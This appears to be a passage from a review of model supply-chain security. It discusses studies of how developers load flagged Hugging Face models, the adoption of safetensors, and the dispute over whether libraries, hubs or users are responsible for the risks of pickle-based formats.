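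Published code provides evidence of how people use downloaded models in practice. Nguyen and colleagues took 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI had flagged and found references to 3,757 of them in 5,040 GitHub repositories. None of the recurring usage patterns they found in this code included checking a model's hash or origin. They judged 553 of the 554 places where the code loaded a flagged model to be vulnerable.

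That last figure is probably much too high. It includes PyTorch calls that omit `weights_only` and Keras calls that omit `safe_mode`, although both settings are on by default in current versions. A flagged model isn't necessarily malicious, and the model with the most references was one of Hugging Face's own test files. The 48 places where developers explicitly turned on remote code are better evidence of risky habits.

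Less research exists on how people choose a format. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) found that safetensors was spreading, but many of the conversions came from Hugging Face's automatic tool, and most developers ignored the tool's offers to convert their models. So a growing share of safetensors files is weak evidence that publishers are thinking about security.

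### Whose job is it?

Many library maintainers hold that loading a model means running a program, so users should load only models they trust. PyTorch's documentation has warned that "models are programs". When Digregorio and colleagues reported that Keras ignored its `safe_mode` setting for older files, Google's security team marked the problem as infeasible to fix. The team told them that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code" and that `safe_mode` was "maybe a poor name".

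The researchers accept that shared models are code, but they object to a setting called "safe mode" or a green label on a hub, because these imply protection that the maintainers say they can't give. Their survey suggests that many users believe they have this protection. Keras's developers seem to have taken the objection seriously, because they fixed the problem that Google's security team had declined to treat as a vulnerability.

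The maintainers are right about formats that can rebuild any Python object, but loading a model or dataset doesn't have to involve running its publisher's code. Safetensors shows this for weights, and Hugging Face showed it for datasets by removing loading scripts. Developers who keep a more powerful format for convenience have chosen to accept the risk, and it is fair to expect them to describe it accurately. Even an accurate description can mislead, though. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* describes safetensors as guaranteeing "no remote code execution", which is reasonable for the weights file, but a hurried reader could easily apply it to the whole repository.

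Nguyen and colleagues argue that responsibility for security is not clearly divided between libraries, hubs and users. The libraries make protection optional, and the hubs put warnings on web pages that programmers never see when they load a model by name. Tools such as `pip-audit` warn programmers when their project uses a software package with a known flaw, but models have no mature equivalent. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the function most libraries use to download from Hugging Face should warn about flagged models or ask for approval. At present, that would interrupt people constantly because so many pickle files carry a caution label.

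A hub could review every model before publishing it. OpenMMLab, a collection of computer-vision projects, does this, but it had only 16 repositories when Siddiq and colleagues studied it, while Hugging Face has more than three million.
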